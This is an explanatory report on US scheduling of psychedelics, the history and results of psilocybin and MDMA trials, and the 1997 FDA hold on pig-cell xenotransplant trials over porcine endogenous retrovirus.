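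Even after a psychedelic medicine is approved, the substance in it could stay in Schedule I. Johnson and Arora, in *Beware the Bifurcated Schedule for Psychedelics*, describe how the DEA moved Marinol, a capsule of synthetic THC, to Schedule II in 1986 but left cannabis and every unapproved THC product in Schedule I. If the DEA treated psilocybin that way, patients could get one company's product, but a university laboratory using psilocybin from another source would still need a Schedule I registration. Johnson and Arora oppose such a split unless the product is shown to be safer or less open to abuse than the substance in it, and they have a good case on the pharmacology.

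### The MDMA dispute

Congress did not define "accepted medical use", and the DEA had to defend its own definition when it tried to schedule MDMA (ecstasy). Merck's patent on MDMA dated from before the First World War and had long expired. From the late 1970s, some American psychotherapists gave the drug to patients legally, because it was not yet a scheduled drug. By the early 1980s, dealers were also selling it openly in Texas bars.

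In July 1984 the DEA proposed placing MDMA in Schedule I. Several psychiatrists and researchers, including Lester Grinspoon of Harvard, requested a hearing to argue for a less restrictive schedule. While the case was pending, the DEA used its new emergency power to put the drug in Schedule I from 1 July 1985. It cited growing abuse and a study in which MDA, a close chemical relative, had destroyed nerve endings in rats' brains.

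In May 1986, Francis Young, the DEA's administrative law judge, recommended placing MDMA in Schedule III. In his view, the medical community decides whether a drug has an accepted medical use, and enough competent psychiatrists had accepted MDMA's. But his decision was only advice to the DEA's administrator, John Lawn, who rejected it and placed MDMA permanently in Schedule I that November. Lawn reasoned that a drug without FDA approval has no accepted medical use. According to Scientific American's *Turn On, Tune In, Get Better*, two groups campaigning for drug reform cite this episode as an example of the DEA unfairly obstructing research.

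Grinspoon took the DEA to court over its Schedule I listing of MDMA. In September 1987 a federal appeals court in Boston set the listing aside, ruling that Lawn, the DEA's administrator, could not treat the lack of FDA approval as conclusive proof that the drug had no accepted medical use. MDMA was unscheduled again for about three months. Lawn then drew up eight criteria for accepted medical use, found that MDMA failed them, and returned it to Schedule I on 23 March 1988.

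Lawn had a better case than his critics usually allow. The psychiatrists' evidence was case reports and their own clinical experience, and the LSD trials of the 1960s had shown that controlled results could fall far short of early enthusiasm. But his first test, FDA approval, was a poor one, since a drug may lack approval because no company has applied for it. MDMA had no patent and no sponsor, so under that test a lack of commercial interest counted as a lack of accepted medical use.

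### A test that moved

The eight criteria did not last either. In 1991 a federal appeals court in Washington, hearing a case about marijuana, doubted that any Schedule I drug could meet some of them, such as being generally available or in use by a substantial share of doctors. The DEA replaced them in 1992 with a five-part test, and the court accepted it two years later. Under this test a drug has an accepted medical use only if:

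1. its chemistry is known and reproducible;
2. there are adequate safety studies;
3. adequate and well-controlled studies prove that it works;
4. qualified experts accept it;
5. the scientific evidence is widely available.

The third part is the most expensive to meet. It repeats the FDA's standard of proof for new drugs, so although the DEA no longer required FDA approval, it still required most of the evidence behind it.

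The test changed again over marijuana in 2023, when the health department applied an easier one with two parts. A drug passed if licensed practitioners had widespread experience with its medical use under state programmes and credible science supported at least one of those uses. FDA Law Blog reports that, on the first part, the department found that 30,000 practitioners were authorised to recommend marijuana to more than six million patients. In April 2024 the Justice Department's legal office advised that the DEA's five-part test was too narrow and that a drug could qualify under the two-part test instead.

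Even the easier, two-part test would be hard for psychedelics to pass, because it accepts experience with a large number of patients in place of trials, and only a drug that is already widely used has that many. Oregon and Colorado let trained facilitators give adults psilocybin at licensed centres, and National Law Review's *What the Marijuana Rescheduling Order Means for Psychedelics* (2026) suggests that these programmes could produce evidence comparable to that from medical marijuana. They may, but the facilitators don't have to be doctors, and two states are a small base for such evidence.

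In September 2026, federal auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the people applying these tests lacked comprehensive written procedures. According to High Times' *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*, the DEA had no policy on how to carry out the eight-factor analysis or weigh the health department's advice, and the FDA had none on how its scientists should prepare that advice. The auditors worried that the process depends on who holds the jobs.

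They also found that between 2020 and 2025 the DEA made final decisions on 84 substances that required a health department evaluation, and it followed the department's recommendation on all 84. This counts against the idea that a police agency is overruling the doctors. Whatever happened in 1986, the health department now shares responsibility for what is in Schedule I.

### The treaty, and why marijuana's shortcut is closed

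International law also restricts psychedelics. The United Nations Convention on Psychotropic Substances, which governments signed in Vienna in February 1971, puts LSD, psilocybin and mescaline in the strictest of its four schedules. Member states must forbid all use of these drugs except for scientific and "very limited medical purposes", by authorised people in institutions that the government runs or has approved. The treaty therefore permits research, but ordinary prescribing is much harder to reconcile with it.

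Loosening a treaty listing is slow. A member state or the World Health Organization (WHO) has to propose the change, the WHO assesses the drug, and two-thirds of the 53 countries on the UN's drugs commission must agree. The commission added MDMA to the strictest schedule in February 1986, three months before Young recommended Schedule III in Washington. The WHO's experts had supported the listing but also urged governments to make research on MDMA easier.

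Treaty decisions also lead to new drug listings in the United States. The DEA (2026) explains in an order on a synthetic cannabinoid that the Controlled Substances Act sets out a procedure for responding when the UN notifies the United States of a scheduling decision. US officials can cite the treaty when they want to tighten control of a drug on the UN's list, but must take it into account when they want to relax control.

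On 23 April 2026 the Justice Department released an order that immediately moved two categories of marijuana from Schedule I to Schedule III. Ropes & Gray's *Clearing the Haze* (2026) identifies them as marijuana in FDA-approved products and marijuana covered by a state medical licence. The order relied on section 811(d)(1) of the Act, which lets the Attorney General put a drug in whichever schedule he thinks best fits American treaty obligations, without making the usual findings or inviting public comment.

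However, that section covers only treaties in effect on 27 October 1970, the day the Act became law. The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, which governs cannabis, qualifies. The psychotropics convention was signed four months after that date and came into force only in 1976, so the shortcut is almost certainly unavailable for psilocybin, LSD or MDMA, as the National Law Review points out. Opponents have challenged the order on marijuana in the federal appeals court in Washington, and the court may also reject the shortcut for that drug. The final briefs would be due in February 2027 under the schedule reported in Legal 500's *The Week In Weed* (2026).

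Without a shortcut, psychedelics have to go through ordinary formal rulemaking. According to the National Law Review, a decision reached this way would be legally sounder, which is probably right. But the process has been slow and difficult for the rest of marijuana. After the health department's 2023 evaluation, the Attorney General proposed Schedule III in May 2024 and received more than 43,500 comments. A judge halted the hearing in January 2025 during an appeal. Gibson Dunn's *DEA Downschedules State Medical Marijuana to Schedule III* reports that the DEA's only administrative law judge retired that July.

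A new hearing opened in June 2026 and took eleven days of testimony. In September the new judge paused the case because opponents wanted to add the GAO report to the record. In October he refused to reopen the hearing but allowed more written arguments, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). Three years after the evaluation there was still no decision, even though millions of patients used the drug and the president had ordered his officials to finish the rescheduling.

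### The DEA's new proposals

Meanwhile, the DEA has been adding, or trying to add, psychedelics to Schedule I. In 2022 it proposed listing two laboratory chemicals, DOI and DOC. It withdrew the proposal when scientists objected, then tried again in December 2023. According to Gorsline and Hardman's *Dispatch From the DEA*, the hearing that followed was the first in-person hearing since MDMA's to substantively contest a psychedelic's scheduling.

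The evidence against DOI was thin. *Recommended Rulings, Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Decision* (Soeffing, 2025) records that both sides agreed that the medical literature did not document any human use of DOI, and that there were no reports of a death or distressing reaction. The DEA relied partly on anonymous accounts posted online, though both sides agreed that without a chemical test nobody can know what those people had taken. The DEA had somewhat more evidence on DOC, including one death and two hospitalisations, but other drugs were involved each time. The judge, Soeffing, nevertheless recommended Schedule I for both in June 2025. Marijuana Moment's *DEA Judge Sides With Agency On Proposal To Ban Two Psychedelics* reports that he found substantial evidence on all three statutory requirements and cited the UN's listing of DOC. The DEA's administrator makes the final decision,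 as in 1986.

Students for Sensible Drug Policy, a campaign group, claims that the case it took part in was the first in which the DEA formally considered harm to research. That is plausible, because the eight factors in the statute don't include the value of the studies that a listing would discourage, so an official can apply the law correctly without considering that harm.

On 23 September 2026 the DEA proposed Schedule I for five more compounds: 4-OH-DiPT, 5-MeO-AMT, 5-MeO-MiPT, 5-MeO-DET and DiPT. All are tryptamines, the chemical family that includes psilocybin. The DEA had proposed the same listing in January 2022 but withdrew it that July to get an updated evaluation from the health department. That evaluation arrived in April 2026 and recommended Schedule I for all five. In its first proposal, the DEA (2022) counted 31 domestic suppliers of the compounds and found no evidence of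 significant diversion from legitimate suppliers.

Two of the five compounds are connected to possible medicines. The body converts luvesilocin, an experimental drug for postpartum depression, into 4-OH-DiPT. In February the FDA gave luvesilocin a "breakthrough therapy" designation, which speeds up development but isn't a finding that the drug works. Mindstate Design Labs has tested a form of 5-MeO-MiPT in 47 healthy volunteers. Psychedelics Today's *Weekly Psychedelic Policy Briefing* (2026) reports that the DEA expects the rule to affect few researchers, since none of the five compounds has an IND. The DEA's notice does not mention luvesilocin or make clear whether listing 4-OH-DiPT would cover it.

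Under the proposal, researchers registered for another Schedule I drug could continue working if they applied to add the new compounds within 90 days of the rule taking effect. Everyone else would have to stop until the DEA registered them. The listing would also be permanent, unlike those the DEA makes by temporary order. For example, DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) gives an end date of 26 August 2028 for the temporary order issued in August 2026 on three chemicals related to kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects.

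The comment period on the DEA's proposal to schedule the five tryptamines closed on 23 October. Students for Sensible Drug Policy, two young scientists and Mindstate have asked for a hearing. They expected an answer within one to two months, according to their press release, *Scientists Launch Legal Challenge to DEA's Proposed Psychedelic Scheduling* (2026). The rule was still a proposal at the end of October.

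### Did scheduling block the research?

The best-known case against these restrictions is *Effects of Schedule I drug laws on neuroscience research and treatment innovation*, a 2013 article in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* by David Nutt, the forensic chemist Leslie King and the pharmacologist David Nichols. They argued that national laws and the UN treaties held back both brain science and new treatments, with little evidence that they reduced harm, and wanted governments to relax the controls on research. A federal health agency has since agreed in part, noting in an August 2026 report that Schedule I status had hampered studies for decades, according to *States Should Start Planning Now For FDA Approval Of Psychedelics* (Angell, 2026).

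The usual reply is that money, patents and stigma mattered more than scheduling. One test is whether similar unscheduled drugs attracted more clinical research, as they should have if scheduling was the main obstacle.

On the whole, the restrictions don't explain the lack of research, since psychedelics that were legal to use also went largely unstudied. Therapists could legally use MDMA for years before 1985, but no controlled trial tested it as a treatment in that period. DOI has never been in Schedule I, yet the medical literature has no record of anyone giving it to a person. The five tryptamines were also unscheduled for decades, and human trials of the Mindstate and luvesilocin compounds began only when companies funded them. Luvesilocin is patented, whereas the patents on LSD and MDMA had expired by the time their troubles began.

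All of these comparisons are imperfect. MDMA therapists avoided publicity because they feared it would get the drug banned, so the threat of scheduling may have discouraged trials before the drug was listed. DOI is a poor candidate for a medicine because its effects can last most of a day. Still, three fields had little research without a Schedule I listing, which is some evidence against the view that the listing explains most of the inactivity.

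The recent growth of research is even harder to reconcile with the claim that Schedule I listing itself made trials impossible. National Law Review's *Psychedelics Move Toward the Mainstream* reports that an FDA official at a conference in October 2026 counted 433 investigational new drug applications (INDs) for psychedelics. About 40% of them, or roughly 170, were active, while LSD, psilocybin and MDMA all remain in Schedule I. Officials may have applied the rules more generously in later years, and some of the growth may be a response to the executive order of April 2026, but neither would mean that the listing itself had ruled trials out.

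Nutt, King and Nichols have a stronger case in laboratory science, where researchers did turn to unscheduled chemicals. Researchers use DOI to study how serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, acts on the receptor that psychedelics target, and the DEA's opponents argued that DOI's legal status was part of its appeal. Theresa Carbonaro, the DEA's expert witness against DOI, wrote her doctoral thesis on DMT, a Schedule I drug, and on DiPT, one of the five tryptamines the agency now wants to schedule. She later worked on a psilocybin study with 20 participants at Johns Hopkins. Her career shows that Schedule I research was possible at a well-equipped university, but not how many students chose another subject.

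Stigma is the hardest of the rival explanations to separate from the rule, because the rule adds to it. A university's lawyers and a funder's board are likely to think worse of a drug that is listed beside heroin. The stigma also had other sources, and by 1966 it was already strong enough to help drive Sandoz away. But a listing can preserve a bad reputation long after people have forgotten how it began.

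On this evidence, Schedule I probably prolonged the halt in clinical research but was not its main cause. The lack of funding for large trials mattered more, and the listing made that problem worse by making trials more expensive. The extra cost is also harder for individual researchers to bear than for companies. A company preparing a trial that will cost tens of millions of dollars can hire someone to handle the registrations and buy a safe. Janelle Lanham, one of the scientists asking for the hearing, finished her doctorate in December 2025 using four of the five tryptamines. If a journal's reviewers want another experiment, she may need a new federal registration to run it.

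## How did psychedelic trials resume, and what have they shown?

In 1990 Rick Strassman, a psychiatrist at the University of New Mexico, began injecting volunteers with DMT, a psychedelic whose effects last less than an hour. DMT was in Schedule I, and still is. The Maryland programme had treated patients until 1976, so the gap was about fourteen years, although Grob (1998), in *Psychiatric Research with Hallucinogens*, cites Strassman's permission to run the study as the end of "two decades of virtual prohibition".

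Strassman had already failed to get permission for an MDMA study. In *DMT*, his book about the DMT project, he recalls spending 22 months dealing with the DEA and the FDA. He met some obstruction but little outright hostility, and the larger problem was that neither agency had an established way of handling such a request. In *A Report on FDA Approved Human Studies with DMT*, published by the charity Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS), he counts 21 months, 18 spent looking for a source of the drug and three making sure that it met the FDA's purity standards.

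So most of the delay came from trying to obtain the DMT. Schedule I was still partly to blame, because few manufacturers would go through its paperwork for one customer. David Nichols, the pharmacologist who later co-wrote the 2013 article against Schedule I, eventually made the drug.

In 1991 Strassman published *Human Hallucinogenic Drug Research in the United States*, an account of the process written partly as a guide for colleagues. He admitted that the regulatory hurdles had discouraged investigators, but thought that persistent researchers could overcome them. The FDA soon made this easier. In July 1992 it consulted its outside advisers on drug abuse, who supported holding psychedelic studies to the same standards as other drug studies. Later that year it let Charles Grob give MDMA to healthy volunteers.

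Very little of the evidence behind these decisions was new. Strassman (1995), in *Hallucinogenic Drugs in Psychiatric Research and Treatment*, reviewed the older research, which covered thousands of patients and volunteers, and judged its safety acceptable where investigators had screened, supervised and followed up their subjects. Officials could have read most of those studies in 1976. The law hadn't changed in the researchers' favour either. The difference around 1990 was a persistent applicant and officials willing to work out a procedure with him.

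### Who paid

Strassman had some federal money from the National Institute on Drug Abuse, but public funders mostly avoided psychedelic treatments for the next thirty years. Private donors funded the work instead. MAPS raised well over $100 million from its founding in 1986, much of it to turn MDMA into a medicine. The Heffter Research Institute, which Nichols and other scientists founded in 1993, used donations to pay for several early psilocybin studies. In 2021, Johns Hopkins University won what it called the first federal grant in half a century for a trial of a psychedelic as a treatment.

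The best-known study of the restart also came from Johns Hopkins, in 2006. Roland Griffiths and his colleagues recruited 36 healthy adults who had never taken a psychedelic. In the main comparison, 30 of them received a high dose of psilocybin in one session and the stimulant methylphenidate in another. About two-thirds later rated the psilocybin session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. A private group, the Council on Spiritual Practices, shared the cost with the National Institute on Drug Abuse. Because the volunteers weren't ill, the study couldn't show that psilocybin treats any illness. Still, *First Phase 3 psilocybin data clears the bar for treatment-resistant depression* (Buntz, 2026) credits it with helping to revive interest in psychedelics as treatments.

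Sixteen years passed between Strassman's first injections and the Johns Hopkins paper, which is slow for a field that regulators had agreed to treat normally. The small number of donors probably caused more of the delay than the DEA did.

Funding grew after the FDA began granting breakthrough designations to psychedelics. MDMA received one for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in 2017, and psilocybin received one in 2018 and another in 2019, according to *Depressive disorders*, a review of psychiatric drugs. The 2018 designation went to Compass Pathways, a London company that had developed COMP360, its own synthetic form of psilocybin. The psilocybin molecule can no longer be patented, but Compass holds patents on a crystalline form of it. Those patents gave investors a reason to pay for large trials, which nobody had with LSD after Sandoz's patent expired. Compass spent $79 million on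 research and development in the first nine months of 2026 and ended that period with $444 million in cash, according to Compass Pathways (2026).

### MDMA and the refusal of 2024

MDMA reached the FDA first. Lykos Therapeutics, which grew out of MAPS, submitted two Phase 3 trials, the large late-stage studies that the FDA normally requires for approval. Patients with PTSD took either MDMA or a placebo in three day-long sessions about a month apart, with two therapists present, and had further talking therapy between sessions. The trials measured symptoms on a scale from 0 to 80. In the first, with 90 participants, scores fell by 24.4 points on MDMA and 13.9 on placebo. In the second, with 104 participants, they fell by 23.7 and 14.8.

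Those are large differences for psychiatry. In the second trial, however, about 94% of the people who received MDMA and 75% of those who received placebo guessed correctly which they had taken. Investigators in the 1960s had the same problem with LSD. In June 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted nine to two that the data did not show that the treatment was effective, and in August the agency refused to approve it.

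Buntz reports that the FDA objected to the trials' design and asked for a third trial. Psychiatric Times' *FDA Fast-Tracks Psychedelic Therapies for Depression, PTSD, and Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026) adds two more specific concerns, that patients could tell what they had taken and that the benefit might not last. The FDA's reviewers had also complained that investigators did not record effects such as euphoria, information the agency needs to judge how likely people are to abuse a drug.

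Lykos had some reason to feel badly treated, since the FDA had agreed to the trial design in 2017 knowing that participants could probably tell whether they had received the drug. A third trial with an inert placebo would have the same flaw. But Lykos could have avoided the other two complaints with better records and longer follow-up. Such complaints are also common reasons for rejecting drugs with no history of recreational use. The refusal is poor evidence that the old stigma still influenced the FDA, particularly as the agency had spent seven years supporting the drug's development.

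### Psilocybin for depression

COMP360 is a treatment for depression that has not improved after at least two antidepressants. Compass measured its effect on the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), which runs from 0 to 60, where higher scores mean worse depression. All three main trials of COMP360 were randomised and double-blind.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Extra fall in MADRS score (95% confidence interval) |
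|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2b | 233 | One dose, 25 mg against 1 mg, at week 3 | 6.6 (2.9 to 10.2) |
| COMP005 (Phase 3) | 258 | One dose, 25 mg against placebo, at week 6 | 3.6 (1.5 to 5.7) |
| COMP006 (Phase 3) | 581 | Two doses, 25 mg against 1 mg, at week 6 | 3.8 (1.8 to 5.8) |

COMP005 and COMP006 were Phase 3 trials of psilocybin. In COMP005, 171 people took psilocybin and 87 took placebo. In COMP006, 296 people took 25 mg twice, three weeks apart, while 142 took 10 mg and 143 took 1 mg. Both trials had p-values below 0.001, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

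The size of the effect is less impressive. It was more than 40% smaller in the larger trials than in the Phase 2b trial, though the later measurement may explain some of the difference. For comparison, Johnson & Johnson's esketamine spray, which the FDA approved for the same condition in 2019, beat placebo by about 4 points in its main short-term trial. Compass calls its results clinically meaningful, and reports that 25% of the high-dose patients in COMP005 and 39% in COMP006 had a meaningful improvement. Buntz points out that the company counted any fall of at least 25% in a patient's score as meaningful, whereas antidepressant trials normally require 50%. Compass's February release doesn't give the matching percentages for patients on placebo or 1 mg, so readers can't tell from it how many of those improvements came from the drug.

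Patients could probably tell a full dose from placebo or 1 mg here too, so the true effect may be smaller than 3.6 points. It is unlikely to be much larger, although some small trials suggest otherwise. *Psilocybin-assisted therapy for treatment-resistant major depressive disorder in a public healthcare setting*, a trial with 60 patients at one National Health Service site in England, found a difference of 10.4 points after three weeks. Its confidence interval, from about 6 to 15, does not overlap with those of the Phase 3 trials. Other studies found less. In one with 59 patients, which *Psychedelic assisted psychotherapy (2020–2025)* summarises, psilocybin did not significantly outperform the common antidepressant escitalopram on the main measure. The three-arm EPISODE trial also missed its main target, according to *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns*, although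 patients given 25 mg did better on several secondary measures.

Compass counted 11 serious adverse events among eight patients (5%) in the high-dose arm of COMP005 over 26 weeks, and six among six patients (2%) in the high-dose arm of COMP006 by the time of that trial's first results. Quartr's *COMPASS Pathways (CMPS) Study result summary* gives a more useful comparison, with rates for COMP006 over 26 weeks of 5.7% on 25 mg and 6.3% on 1 mg. On these figures, psilocybin caused few of the serious events, if any, and the rest happened because the patients were very ill.

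Suicide is the obvious worry. BioSpace's *Compass' psilocybin depression drug works for the long haul* reports that one patient who had taken the drug in COMP006 died by suicide 80 days after dosing, and that the investigator judged the death unrelated. In February, the trials' independent safety board had found no meaningful imbalance in suicidality between the arms. But with a few hundred patients per arm, neither trial could detect a small increase in an event as rare as suicide.

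### Does the benefit last?

How long the benefit lasts matters more for psilocybin than for most antidepressants, because its main appeal is that patients would need only a few doses a year. In COMP006, the patients who had improved by week 6 generally kept their improvement through week 26. Of those patients, 30% later went into remission, which is about 12% of everyone who received the high dose.

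Compass Pathways presents the one-year results from COMP005 enthusiastically. From week 26, patients in either arm could take a 25 mg dose, and everyone knew what they were getting. Among people from the original psilocybin arm who took this dose, the average score at week 52 was 13 points lower than at the start of the trial. In the six weeks after the dose, 40% to 45% of those who took it had at least halved their scores, and about 30% were in remission.

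The 13-point and 3.6-point figures aren't directly comparable. The 3.6 points are the difference between psilocybin and placebo, while the 13 points also include the effects of everything else that happened to these patients in a year. The 13-point figure also covers only 90 of the 171 people who started in that arm. About 30% of all participants had left the trial before the open phase, and people who feel no better are more likely to leave. The results are compatible with a lasting benefit for a minority of patients but can't establish one.

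### The push from Washington

On 18 April 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14401, which directed federal agencies to speed up research on psychedelic drugs and the review of applications. Howard's *FDA moves to fast-track review of psilocybin and methylone for mental health* reports that the order also offered states $50 million to study the drugs. Six days later the FDA gave priority vouchers to three companies. Two were developing psilocybin, one for treatment-resistant depression and the other for major depression, and the third was testing methylone, a relative of MDMA, for PTSD. When a company has a voucher, the FDA aims to finish its review in one to two months. Before the order, the FDA had turned down some companies that asked for faster review, according to Melissa Lavasani, who runs an advocacy group for psychedelic medicine.

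The FDA also allowed the first American trial of a drug related to ibogaine, a plant psychedelic with known heart risks. The American Psychiatric Association welcomed the research money but said the evidence did not yet support using these therapies outside of studies.

In July the FDA finished its guidance on how to run psychedelic trials, and on 14 September it held a public hearing about how doctors might use the drugs if it approved them. Mondaq's *FDA Holds Landmark Public Hearing On The Future Therapeutic Use* (2026) reports more than 18,000 registrations and about 80 speakers. The topics were staff training, patient safety, access and data collection, and the agenda excluded individual applications and scheduling. BioSpace's *Stakeholders urge FDA to define data, treatment standards* reports that most speakers favoured a route to approval. It also notes that Michael Davis, the head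 of the FDA's drug centre, used to be chief medical officer at Usona, a psychedelics research organisation. A sceptic in 2026 could reasonably worry that officials are biased in favour of psychedelic researchers, whereas researchers in the 1960s complained that officials were against them.

*NDA Submission Complete* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that Compass completed its application to the FDA for COMP360 on 9 November 2026. Approval would be the FDA's first for a classic psychedelic. The FDA had not decided by 4 December, when finanzen.at's *Everything Investors Need to Know About Compass Pathways Before the FDA Decides* (2026) expected a decision in early 2027.

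The final guidance might cause difficulty for Compass, because it discusses 12 months of blinded data on durability, and the company's trials were blinded for only 26 weeks. Compass's chief executive told investors he did not expect this to affect the review, according to MarketBeat's *Compass Pathways Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*. Its chief medical officer had earlier said the FDA asked for only 12 weeks.

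After approval, the DEA and the states would still have to reschedule the drug, and Compass Pathways lists a delay in rescheduling among the risks to its planned launch in the first half of 2027.

### What the freeze cost

The available numbers allow a rough estimate of the loss from the halt in research, although each input could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Multiplying the best recent results by fifty years would overstate the loss, because a drug helps patients only if it works, somebody proves it, and doctors use it.

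Compass says that 4 million Americans have treatment-resistant depression and that the only medicine on the market for it has reached less than 3% of them. Suppose psilocybin had reached a similar share, 3%, or 120,000 people. In the Phase 2b trial, 20% of high-dose patients had a response that lasted to week 12, compared with about 10% of those on 1 mg. The Phase 3 effect was a little over half as large, so suppose one patient in twenty gets a lasting benefit because of the drug, with repeat doses when needed. Then about 6,000 people would be substantially better at any given time, and each year without the drug means the loss of about 6,000 person-years of relief.

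If research had continued after 1976 and produced an approved drug by 1987, the year the FDA approved Prozac, the delay until 2027 would be 40 years and the loss about 240,000 person-years. Schedule I accounts for only part of that loss. Strassman needed 21 months to get started, and the British psilocybin trial took 32 months from grant to first dose. A development programme with three or four studies in a row might lose five to ten years to such delays, or 30,000 to 60,000 person-years. That is a great deal of misery, but much less than the lost cure for mental illness that some advocates describe.

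Even the figure of 240,000 rests on the assumption that researchers in the 1970s would have succeeded, which is doubtful. The confidence interval in COMP005 implies that patients' results varied by about 8 points around the average. With that much variation, a trial needs roughly 160 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.6 points. With 72 patients, the size of Leo Hollister's LSD study, the chance would have been slightly less than 50%. The depression scale that Compass used did not exist until 1979. Regulators could also have rejected an application in 1980 because of failed blinding, which contributed to a rejection in 2024.

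But if research had continued, the field would also have had forty more years to work on such problems. Researchers might have learned which patients benefit, how many doses they need and how much the therapy contributes, all of which are still mostly unknown. Laboratory scientists would have gained too, though nobody can quantify how much.

The estimate also covers only one drug and one illness. In the old alcoholism trials, LSD helped about one extra patient in six for some months, and alcoholism is so common that even modest use of LSD to treat it could have doubled the estimate. LSD is now back in late-stage trials, and on the day of the FDA's hearing, Definium Therapeutics announced its third successful Phase 3 trial of the drug.

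## What did the pig retrovirus finding show, and which trials were stopped?

On 16 October 1997, the FDA put every American trial using live pig cells, tissues or organs on clinical hold. Seven months earlier, virologists in London had reported that a retrovirus in pigs' own DNA could infect human cells. By late January 1998, the agency was releasing trials from the hold, and one company was putting pig cells into patients' brains. This was the best-known halt in the field, and for the first trials released it lasted little more than three months. Some other restrictions from those years, in the United States and abroad, lasted much longer.

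### A virus in the pig's own DNA

A retrovirus, such as HIV, stores its genes as RNA. When it infects a cell, it copies them into DNA and inserts the copy into one of the cell's chromosomes, and the cell then makes new virus from it. Very occasionally, a retrovirus infects a cell that becomes an egg or a sperm, and an offspring that develops from that egg or sperm inherits the viral genes in every cell. Biologists call such an inherited virus endogenous.

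All pigs carry porcine endogenous retrovirus (PERV), usually in around 60 copies, according to Denner's *Virus Safety of Xenotransplantation* (2022). The virus lies dormant and causes them no disease. Farmers can keep most infections out of a herd by delivering piglets by caesarean section and raising them in isolation. This doesn't work for PERV because piglets already have the virus before birth, according to *PERVading strategies and infectious risk for clinical xenotransplantation* (McGregor, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2018).

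Selective breeding can reduce the risk, since pigs differ in which copies they have and some miniature pigs don't pass the virus to human cells in the laboratory. But to eliminate PERV, a breeder would have to find, for each of the 60 or so copies, pigs that lack it.

The London finding came when the field was hopeful. The British firm Imutran had produced pigs with a human gene meant to protect their organs from rejection. *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion* recounts that two of ten monkeys with hearts from such pigs had survived for more than 60 days. One journalist compared the result to the first human heart transplant.

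Clive Patience, Yasuhiro Takeuchi and Robin Weiss published *Infection of human cells by an endogenous retrovirus of pigs* (1997) in *Nature Medicine* that March. They studied two lines of pig kidney cells that released retrovirus particles on their own. Virus separated from the cells of one line, PK-15, infected pig cells, mink cells and a human kidney line called 293. The researchers then irradiated PK-15 cells to stop them from multiplying and grew them together with human cells. With this closer contact, the virus infected more kinds of human cell, including fibroblasts, which make connective tissue, and the B and T cells of the immune system.

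PERV infected the human cells only "with some difficulty", according to Seachrist, who covered the subject for the trade newsletter BioWorld. Cells in a dish also have no immune system to protect them. The experiment was the first to show that PERV can infect human cells, but it couldn't establish whether a transplant patient would catch the virus, fall ill or pass it on.

Follow-up work made it less likely that the finding was peculiar to one cell line. Later in 1997, *Two sets of human-tropic pig retrovirus*, by Le Tissier, Stoye and colleagues, described two classes of PERV that could infect human cells. The U.S. Public Health Service's *PHS Guideline on Infectious Disease Issues in Xenotransplantation* (2001) also reports that several types of pig cell produced infectious virus.

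The guideline also says that human blood serum destroys PERV that comes straight from pig cells, but that the virus resists serum after one passage through human cells. This is probably because a retrovirus wraps itself in membrane from the cell that made it, and pig membrane carries a sugar that human membrane lacks and human antibodies attack. Surgeons hoped to make pig organs last longer by removing those antibodies from the patient or by altering the pigs so that their organs would survive the attack. Either step might also protect the virus, which could make the transplant more dangerous to other people.

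### Who bears the risk

In most drug trials, the volunteers take the risks and may also benefit. But a transplant patient who caught PERV might infect a spouse, a nurse or a stranger who had not agreed to the risk.

The *Report on the State of the Science in Xenotransplantation* (2004), a draft from the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Xenotransplantation, which advised the US health secretary, explains the concern using the example of HIV-1. That virus causes no symptoms in chimpanzees, but it caused AIDS when it reached people, after a delay so long that it could spread for years before anyone noticed. With HIV a recent example, doctors in 1997 could take little comfort from the fact that PERV doesn't harm pigs.

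People have farmed and butchered pigs for thousands of years with no known case of disease from PERV, which is somewhat reassuring. But a transplant carries living pig cells past the skin and the body's other barriers, often into a patient taking drugs that suppress the immune system.

Fritz Bach, a transplant surgeon in Boston, called xenotransplantation the inverse of immunisation, because a pig organ might save the patient but harm the population, whereas a vaccine protects the population and occasionally harms the person who receives it. He concluded that the public should have some way to consent to the risk. Antonio Benedi, a transplant recipient and vice president of an organisation for recipients, told the FDA's advisers that he would have refused his transplant if it might have given his family a virus with unknown dangers.

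Officials tried to manage the risk to other people by asking more of the patients. Under the U.S. Public Health Service guideline, recipients should accept monitoring for life, whether or not the treatment works, and archives should keep samples from them and the source pigs for 50 years. The FDA's advisers also wanted to bar recipients and their close contacts from donating blood. Volunteers can normally leave a trial at any time without further obligation. A recipient who stopped coming in for blood tests would be exercising that right but also defeating the main safeguard for everyone else, and the guideline doesn't really resolve this conflict.

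### The hold and the December meeting

The FDA let trials continue for seven months after the London paper. Its order of 16 October then covered all clinical trials of pig products, and the guideline lists three things that sponsors had to develop before they could resume:

1. a test that could detect infectious PERV in the pig material before anyone used it;
2. a test to screen patients for PERV afterwards, with clinical follow-up;
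3. consent forms explaining that the virus can infect human cells in the laboratory and what this could mean for the patient.

Both tests had to be sensitive (rarely missing the virus) and specific (rarely reporting it when it wasn't there). The FDA didn't require proof that pig tissue was safe, which would have been much harder to meet because no laboratory animal could show whether PERV causes disease in people.

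The hold covered only a few trials. By December, about 100 patients had been treated, either with fetal pig brain cells for Parkinson's or Huntington's disease or with a machine that passed their plasma over pig liver cells. The hold didn't interrupt any American trial of whole pig organ transplants, because none had started. None had started by June 2022 either, according to FDA (2022).

Two months into the hold, a special subcommittee met in Rockville, Maryland, to advise the FDA on what to do next. The FDA's *Xenotransplantation Action Plan* gives the date as 17 December.

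The members' only evidence from patients was that none of the roughly 100 people exposed to pig cells had tested positive for PERV. The tests checked blood cells for the virus's genetic material, a method that often misses some common human viruses, such as Epstein-Barr. Those viruses are easier to detect through the antibodies the body makes against them, but no antibody test for PERV existed yet. Even with a perfect test, zero positives in 100 people is compatible with a true infection rate of up to about 3%, which would be alarming for a virus that might spread. Most of these patients had also received far less pig tissue than a whole organ contains.

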